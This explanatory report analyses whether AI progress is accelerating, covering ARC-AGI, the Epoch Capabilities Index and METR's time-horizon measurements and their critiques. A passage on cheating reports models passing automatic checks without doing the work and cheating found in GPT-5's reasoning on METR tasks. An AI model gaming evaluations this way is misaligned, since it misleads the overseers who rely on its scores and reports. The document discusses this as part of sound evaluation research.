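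| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2019 | March 2025 |
| First score above 10% | June 2024 | July 2025 |
| First score above 75% | December 2024 | February 2026 |
| Wait from release to 75% | 61 months | 11 months |
| Wait from 10% to 75% | 6 months | 7 months |

AI mastered the harder test more than five times as fast as the easier one, measured from each test's release, but took slightly longer measured from the first meaningful score. Both calculations are correct, so whether progress appears to have sped up depends on the starting point.

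Measuring from a score of 10% usefully leaves out the years when language models were improving but the puzzles were too hard to show it. However, programs written specially for these puzzles had already scored about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and if they are included, the climb to 75% took four and a half years instead of six months. Those six months also included the arrival of reasoning models, which were unusually good at this sort of puzzle.

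ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player must discover, may be following the same pattern. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, up from a previous record of 7.8%. Some of that gain may come from training on the game format, since the gain on a private test of similar puzzles was much smaller.

Benchmark lifetimes are good evidence that designers can't easily write a test that will stay hard for long, and that a given gap had closed by a given date. But it's hard to infer acceleration from them, because the time taken to solve a benchmark has been roughly flat since 2016, and the earlier fall has many other explanations.

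Progress could be accelerating even if the wait to reach human level stays the same, because AI may start further below human level on newer tests. The table of waits gives some evidence of this. AI closed the gap on GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU at about one percentage point a month, and on GPQA Diamond and OSWorld at about three. The rate for SQuAD, the oldest of the six, was about two, which weakens the pattern slightly. A point on a reading test also doesn't represent the same amount of progress as a point on a graduate physics test, so the comparison needs a common scale. Researchers can build one from the scores of models evaluated on several of the same tests.

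## Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its frontier rose by about 6 to 8 points a year until 2024 and has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since. That is good evidence of an acceleration in the strict sense, because the slope itself increased, regardless of what anyone expected. It is less clear what caused the change, how far it extends beyond mathematics and coding, and whether the pace is still rising.

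### How the index joins up different tests

No single benchmark can track progress from 2022 to 2026. GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, in March 2023, so that test couldn't show much of the later progress. FrontierMath is too hard to compare earlier models, since practically every model from 2023 would score zero on it. The index therefore links different tests through models that took more than one of them.

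Epoch AI's data on three mathematics tests show how results from different tests can be linked. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 70% on GSM8K, and GPT-4 did better. But GPT-4 scored only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so that test must be much harder than GSM8K. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77% on OTIS Mock AIME, far above GPT-4. It scored just 11% on FrontierMath, which must be harder again, and GPT-5 then scored 27% on that test. These overlapping results put Llama 2 and GPT-5 on the same scale without requiring them to take the same test.

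To turn these comparisons into numbers, Ho and colleagues assume that every score follows the S-shaped formula from the start of this report, with one addition:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep.

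With every slope set to 1, anyone can work out part of the chain by hand. Run backwards, the formula gives

ability − difficulty = ln[score / (1 − score)]

For GPT-4, this comes to 2.4 on GSM8K and −4.6 on OTIS Mock AIME, so the second test is 7.0 units harder. For o3-mini, it comes to 1.2 on OTIS Mock AIME, which places o3-mini 5.8 units above GPT-4. The least reliable input is GPT-4's score of 1%. If GPT-4 had scored 2%, the distance to o3-mini would shrink by 0.7 units. Scores close to 0% or 100% are imprecise measures of ability, and making up for that takes many overlapping tests.

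A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and training compute, so when the resulting abilities rise in a fairly straight line over time, that trend comes from the scores and not from an assumption about progress.

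According to Epoch AI's overview, the public index has 41 benchmarks, but the set keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven more had been added by July. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Each new result is used to recalculate every model's score, so old scores also change slightly. GPT-4's was 125.8 in one version and 126.2 in another.

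### What a point means

The scale has no natural units. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does adding 100 to every ability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a scale, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A point is one twentieth of the distance between those two models.

So GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a day at 23°C isn't 15% hotter than one at 20°C. The index also can't show whether 14 points a year is fast in absolute terms. But a claim about acceleration only requires comparing the slopes of two lines, and the ratio between them is the same whatever the units. As a rough guide to scale, Epoch AI found when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon.

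In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index is as big an advance as a rise from 140 to 150, but this holds only if the S-shaped formula is right. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. If points have become easier to gain at the top of the scale, the index could rise faster without AI progress speeding up. The essay suggests that the 2024 acceleration, which also appears in METR's time horizon, may be an error common to both measures, because people design benchmarks in response to existing models.

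Nobody can rule that out completely, but it would have to be an error that appeared over about a year, after a period in which the same formula gave a much slower rise.

A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on coding and worse on a test involving images than their overall ability predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. A single score is still adequate for most purposes. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models. But a highly specialised model can get a low score despite excelling at its speciality, and a company can inflate its models' scores by tuning them to popular benchmarks.

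### Finding the bend

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting a line with one bend to the abilities of frontier models. The line fit best with the bend at April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.35 of their units a year before then and by 0.69 a year afterwards. This 1.95-fold speed-up was just short of the twofold rise they had decided to count as a detection.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated. It falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the data were and which period they covered. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study, which seems right, because with so many false alarms it can't establish much on its own.

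Epoch AI then did a closer analysis with the public index, extended back to December 2021. Seventeen models set a new record between then and December 2025. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more freedom, so Epoch AI applied two standard penalties for that freedom. The evidence still favored the bent line, by about 13 to 1 under the milder penalty and 6 to 1 under the stricter one. The bent line also did better in 80% to 90% of 2,000 trials in which Epoch AI redrew the set of record-setting models at random.

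So progress very probably sped up, but these data leave the size and date of the change uncertain. The 90% range for the ratio of the new pace to the old one is 1.3 to 3.1, and the range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also hadn't yet compared the bent line with a smooth, continuously steepening curve, which might have fitted just as well.

One problem is that the early data are sparse. DeepMind's Gopher scored 104 in December 2021, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 119 in March 2022. That is a difference of almost 15 points in about three months, as much as AI now gains in a year. The difference probably reflects imprecise scores, since GPT-3.5's 90% range runs from 104 to 122. The estimate that AI used to gain 8 points a year depends on a few scores like these.

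### Two lines instead of one

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for reasoning models and all others. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.

| From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
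|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-4.5, February 2025 (137.6) | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 25.8 | 14.9 |
| *Parts of the same periods* | | | |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | GPT-4.5, February 2025 (137.6) | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 13.4 | 14.8 |
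| GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 12.5 | 14.9 |

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the first estimate seems to date it too early. It put the bend in April 2024, five months before any of them came out, and even its 90% range ended in August. That estimate required the old and new lines to meet, which helps explain the early date. Epoch AI's separate lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini and o1-preview came out, and if traced backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A method that allows only joined lines has to represent a sudden jump in September as a bend some months earlier.

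That can't be the whole explanation, because the non-reasoning models didn't improve steadily. They gained almost nothing in the year after GPT-4 and then 11 points in the next, including 3.5 by June 2024, before any reasoning models were available. Either progress had already begun to speed up that spring, or GPT-4 had come out so far ahead that the scores understate the underlying progress during the year its rivals spent catching up.

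The slow earlier pace doesn't depend on measuring from GPT-4. In the earlier version of the index, the gain from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 also averages about 6 points a year. But if GPT-3.5's true score was at the bottom of its range, the average would be 11 points a year, and the acceleration would be much smaller.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published its most thorough test of whether progress had accelerated. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and a measure based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that require a model to write working code. Epoch AI built the mathematics index from models' answers to individual questions on several tests, using the same sort of S-shaped formula for each question.

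Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, t is time and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two unconnected straight lines | Reasoning models bring a jump and a different steady pace |
| Bent line | A straight line with at most one bend | The pace changes once, without a jump |
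| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace keeps rising, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | The pace keeps rising, in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The pace rises without limit as the date t₀ approaches |

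A more flexible curve can more closely match the data it is fitted to, including the noise. Epoch AI therefore tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured how well the curve predicted later scores. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this to the end of the series. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

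The choice of models can also create a false acceleration. If companies start to release models more often, a chart has more points in its later years, and those years count for more in the fit. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four versions of each dataset. One included only models that set a record when they came out, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used a value for every day, either holding the record flat until the next one or drawing a straight line between records. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

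The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split, which fits a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a pace two to three times as fast, made the best predictions on these three measures. Its success owes something to hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew that the arrival of reasoning models was a good place to divide the data.

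Several of the steadily rising curves did nearly as well as the top one. When Epoch AI tested the ranking by removing one data point at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, a different curve came out on top fairly often. The study therefore supports the claim that progress sped up much better than it supports any particular account of how. The choice of curve matters because the eight differ far more in their future values than in their past ones. A jump to a new steady pace implies about 14 more points next year, while a hyperbolic curve implies that the index goes to infinity by a specific date.

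The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it looks. The ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, so they are not fully independent. The time horizon comes mostly from software tasks, and the ECI leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Reinforcement learning works best in these areas, and companies have tried hardest to improve them. It would be surprising if progress had sped up as much in every other skill.

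### The measure that didn't speed up

WeirdML is the exception, since a straight line fit its scores better than any of the other curves. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under these limits, which would explain why progress on WeirdML didn't speed up.

If that is correct, WeirdML is a small reason for caution about the other results. It involves coding, which reasoning models are supposed to be good at, yet a change in the working conditions was apparently enough to make the acceleration disappear. A general rise in ability should show up there too.

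But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, and Epoch AI could begin testing predictions only from January 2025, after the change had already happened. With so little earlier data, even a doubling of the pace would be hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence that the acceleration was narrow. A long-running benchmark outside coding and mathematics would help, and Epoch AI names the shortage of such benchmarks as the main limit on its study.

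### Were reasoning models the cause?

The timing roughly fits. Ho and colleagues note that extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, and that every model that raised the frontier over that period was a reasoning model.

More direct evidence comes from models that let users switch extended reasoning on or off, which changes only how long the model works on each problem before answering. Epoch AI's data on the three mathematics tests include ECI scores for both settings. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 3.0 points, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 3.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.4. On OTIS Mock AIME, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 29% to 71%.

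A gain of 3 to 4 points is close to the 4.7-point gap between Epoch AI's two lines in September 2024, so working through problems at length could plausibly account for most of the initial jump. It explains the steeper slope less easily, because a fixed gain would raise the line without making it steeper. The gain would have to keep growing. Among these three models it did grow, by 1.4 points in seven months, but three models from one company are limited evidence.

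The label "reasoning model" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Companies started using much more computing power to generate answers and more reinforcement learning in training, and their models began to write out long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI says its split isn't clean. Switching reasoning off removes the long chains but leaves whatever the model learned from reinforcement learning, so even comparing a model with reasoning on and off can't fully separate the causes.

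More reinforcement learning is probably the best candidate explanation for the steeper slope, because companies could keep adding to it after September 2024. It might also explain why non-reasoning models improved so quickly that year, if their developers were already using more of it. The index can't confirm either idea because it has no information on how developers trained their models.

### One step up or a continuing climb?

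The public index looks much more like a jump to a faster but steady pace, where the acceleration has finished, than a pace that is still rising. People who cite the 2024 speed-up often have a still-rising pace in mind. If the pace is still rising, forecasts based on the last year or two will turn out too low.

The table of scores above splits the reasoning era near its midpoint, at GPT-5. The frontier rose by 14.8 points a year in the first half and 14.9 in the second. All 13 record-setting reasoning models are within about 2 points of Epoch AI's straight line.

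A fit like that could conceal even a gradual doubling of the pace. If the pace had risen from 10 points a year to 20 over those 21 months, the frontier at the halfway point would have been only about 2 points below the straight line from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. GPT-5 is almost exactly on the line, which is evidence against a doubling. But 2 points is no more than the usual uncertainty in one model's score, and GPT-5 Pro, which held the record two months later, was about 2 points below the line.

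The choice of endpoints can also create an apparent speed-up. The frontier gained about 9.5 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then about 18 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. The first period looks slow partly because o1 was well above the trend and GPT-5 Pro was well below it. The record-setting models of spring 2026 were slightly above the trend line, so anyone looking at the chart in June could reasonably have wondered whether it was starting to bend upwards.

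Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in Epoch AI's data from the following two months beat it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6. By mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5, 2 points above the record. That gap is within the normal scatter and is no sign of a slowdown, but it isn't what one would expect if the index were still accelerating.

The models released in autumn 2026 will provide a better test. If Epoch AI's trend line holds until mid-November 2026, a new record-holder would score about 168 points, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174. A score above that range would be real evidence that progress at the public frontier had accelerated again, while a score below it would suggest that progress had started to slow from its 2024 to 2026 pace. A score within the range would fit a steady 14 points a year.

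### Why the lead keeps changing hands

Many people judge the pace of AI by how quickly one leading model replaces another. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Other rankings have similar turnover. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

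How often the lead changes depends as much on the number of serious competitors as on the rate of progress. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year. If one company sets the pace and releases a model every six months, there are two new leaders a year, each 7 points better than the last. If three equally good companies do the same with evenly spaced releases, there are six new leaders a year, each a little over 2 points better than the last. The lead changes three times as often, but AI improves no faster. The Decoder similarly says that the jumps between leaders have become quicker but smaller.

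Release habits also affect how often the lead changes. Epoch AI's September data contain 17 new leaders from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, and in eight cases an OpenAI model replaced another OpenAI model. A company that releases GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 within five months will produce more changes of leader than one that holds the same improvements for a single launch.

The same dates show that how often the lead changes hands is only loosely related to how fast the frontier rises. Between February and September 2024, before the first reasoning models, the median leader held its position for 39 days. After that, the median rose to 52 days, so the lead changed hands slightly less often even though the frontier was rising about twice as fast.

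## How fast is the length of task that AI can complete growing?

The time horizon measures progress in hours of human work, which makes it easier to picture than the ECI but also easier to misread. METR, a research nonprofit, first estimated that the longest horizon was doubling about every seven months. Its newer estimate, for models released since 2023, is about four months. At the earlier rate, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold in a year and 35-fold in three years, compared with 8-fold and 512-fold at the newer rate.

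### How METR measures a time horizon

METR draws tasks of very different lengths from three sets so that it can measure both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and a modern coding agent on the same scale. The easiest set, according to Second Thoughts, has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. HCAST contains larger jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

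METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

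The people METR times have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The time also depends on the person's background. One of the longer tasks involves speeding up a program with a graphics chip, and an engineer who reviewed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that someone who knew nothing about such chips would take longer than METR's figure.

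Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use a computer and runs it six times on each task, for a total of more than 1,000 runs. Staff check the runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks. The result doesn't depend on how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

For each model, METR fits the familiar S-shaped curve, this time with the logarithm of human working time on the horizontal axis:

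success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / task length)))

The base-2 logarithm counts doublings. If a task is as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. For example, a model might have a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7.

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
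| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 11% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against the model's release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of about the same length as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length explains much, but not all, of how difficult a task is for a model.

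Stringing short tasks together does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one problem exposes the next.

### Seven months, then four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method and the seven-month estimate, covered models released from 2019 to early 2025. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's plainer summary, published under the same title in 2025, reported that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, a relationship the method depends on.

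In January 2026 METR replaced the task set with a larger one, version 1.1. It revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. METR then retested 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the doubling time of the frontier on each task set, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
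|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds the doubling time of 196 days to seven months, though six and a half would be closer. The figure "about four months" usually comes from a doubling time of 131 days, which is equivalent to 6.9-fold growth a year, with an interval of 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold.

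Both sets of tasks therefore show faster growth in recent years. However, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 mainly because METR changed the tasks, and new models did not contribute to the drop. On the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

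That is a fair reason to distrust the exact number, but it can't explain the whole speed-up, which was already visible on the old tasks. The comparison is weaker for the years before 2023, because METR has only three models from that period (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) to show the pace before GPT-4. It never ran them on the new tasks, so the "since 2019" figure for version 1.1 uses their results from the old ones.

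### The test set runs out of hard tasks

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't in order to place the model on the scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so imprecise because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little evidence for an upper bound on its 12-hour estimate. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

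In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a record horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a warning to its chart that the current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The formula shows why. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If we assume for simplicity that each takes exactly eight hours and that the slope is 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on about 20 of them (65%), one with a 32-hour horizon on about 24 (77%), and one with a 64-hour horizon on about 27 (86%). Doubling the horizon from 32 to 64 hours adds only about three successes, so a couple of broken tasks, or a couple that a new model happens to be good at, can produce an apparent doubling.

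Choices in the analysis also start to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting procedure. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. This changes the doubling time by only about 4%, because a 20% cut is a third of a doubling and the frontier horizon had doubled more than seven times since GPT-4.

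The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but these are expensive. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task, METR must pay for 120 hours of skilled work to measure how long that one task takes. At $150 an hour, 30 such tasks would cost $540,000 before any AI has attempted them.

In July 2026, METR also proposed a different measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI gets more improvement for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports the first results, from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to reduce the time further.

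The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%. This measure gives partial credit and has no ceiling, since the record can always be made faster. But it comes from a single contest in which the cost of the human work is very uncertain, and it can't yet show a trend.

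### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a much larger revision on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the skills needed for AI research and development are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. They add a measure called the MCI alongside the time horizon, and diagnostics to check whether the horizon still gives sensible results.

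METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set. Others are more open-ended and can't be graded automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

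In one of the judgement tasks, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and said the poor results didn't surprise him.

A result of zero may mean that models are far from being able to design a good test, or that they fall just short of a demanding standard. Only the next few rounds of testing will show which. The result does show that a 16-hour horizon on well-specified software tasks doesn't extend to every kind of work that takes a researcher 16 hours.

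METR can make its test harder by adding long coding tasks or open-ended tasks. It can score long coding tasks automatically, but companies train their models most heavily on this type of work. Open-ended tasks avoid this problem, but someone has to read and judge every answer, and judges will sometimes disagree.

### Are the human times right?

Only five of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 have measured human completion times. The other 26 times are estimates, so the scale is uncertain for long tasks, which now matter most.

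METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead allowed for the small number of attempts behind each time, for times that were guessed, and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than it appears from the successful attempts alone. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

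If the people METR timed are twice as fast as ordinary professionals, all the horizons should be twice as long, which moves the line on a logarithmic chart up without changing its slope. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes METR for using a very small and biased sample of people. That may well be true, and it is a good reason not to quote "12 hours" as a fact about programmers in general. But it only affects the growth rate if the bias differs between short and long tasks.

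METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data. If it did, the long tasks would take a typical person longer than METR estimated, and recent time horizons would be too low. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 24 hours, the doubling time would be 4.1 months. If METR had instead overestimated the long tasks' times by a similar factor, the doubling time would be longer by about as much. Errors of this size are too small to bring the doubling time from about four months back to seven.

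### Cheating, reliability and tidy tasks

Some models succeed by exploiting the scoring, for instance by satisfying the automatic check without doing the work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that a review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. METR searches the runs with language models and keywords, has several people review the suspicious ones, and corrects the scores. When it built version 1.1, it also removed or changed tasks that were easy to exploit. Undetected cheating would inflate the horizons, and the detected cases don't help estimate how many reviewers miss. The trend would also be too steep if newer models cheat more often or hide it better.

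A more popular complaint is that succeeding half the time isn't much use. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and says that the Mythos result showed nothing about reliable performance. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches a given task length nine or ten months after the 50% horizon does. METR answers that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so demanding more reliability shortens the horizon but barely changes how fast it grows.

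The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR gets both numbers from one curve. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that the curve has only two adjustable parameters and can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks and no worse at short ones, its curve will flatten, which can lower its 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. If so, the doubling time could still be right, but the chart wouldn't justify trusting Mythos Preview with a three-hour task.

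People also succeed at fewer than 80% of long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore estimates the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. On this basis, AI would match people on tasks of any length in about 2026 or 2027.

Comparing AI with people instead of a fixed percentage is sensible, but the very short doubling time is largely a result of how the measure is calculated. Both success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the measure is the task length at which the two curves cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. For example, if the human curve is two-thirds as steep as the model's, each doubling of the model's horizon moves the crossing point by three doublings.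 The short doubling time therefore doesn't mean that AI progress is three times faster than METR thought.

The tasks are also much tidier than real work. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences: a program can score every task, the model doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, it rarely has to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few tasks penalise mistakes. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours, far below what a 16-hour horizon implies.

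Again, it matters whether messiness only shortens the tasks AI can complete or also changes how fast their length grows. The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* split its tasks by messiness and found similar trends in each group. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs and requests, the doubling time was shorter, at under three months, though the human times there were estimates.

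METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software. Horizons on other reasoning benchmarks also doubled about every four months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, which puts that skill roughly two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR saw no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the four-month doubling time applies to software and similar reasoning tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a paper on competition-style programming puzzles, also treats horizons as useful summaries that depend on the tasks and the people used to time them, rather than as fixed properties of a model.

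### One faster trend, or a curve that is still steepening?

METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Growth that keeps accelerating would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up, because each later start date leaves out more of the slower years. The 89-day estimate is also based on the least data, and METR published no uncertainty interval for it.

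Lee's list of horizons allows a simple check.

| From | To | Growth | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (4 minutes) | o1, December 2024 (40 minutes) | 10-fold | 6.3 |
| o1, December 2024 (40 minutes) | GPT-5, August 2025 (3 hours) | 4.5-fold | 3.7 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (3 hours) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (12 hours) | 4-fold | 3.0 |

Growth sped up most with the first reasoning models. It may have kept accelerating afterwards, but the last row depends almost entirely on Opus 4.6. The doubling time in that row would be about eight months if Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, and under six weeks if it was 66 hours, the top. Ending the row with Mythos Preview instead, at 16 hours in April 2026, gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, but the range of possible values is almost as wide.

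Changing the scale would strengthen the case for one big speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time adds the same difficulty for AI. In that analysis, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. So going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

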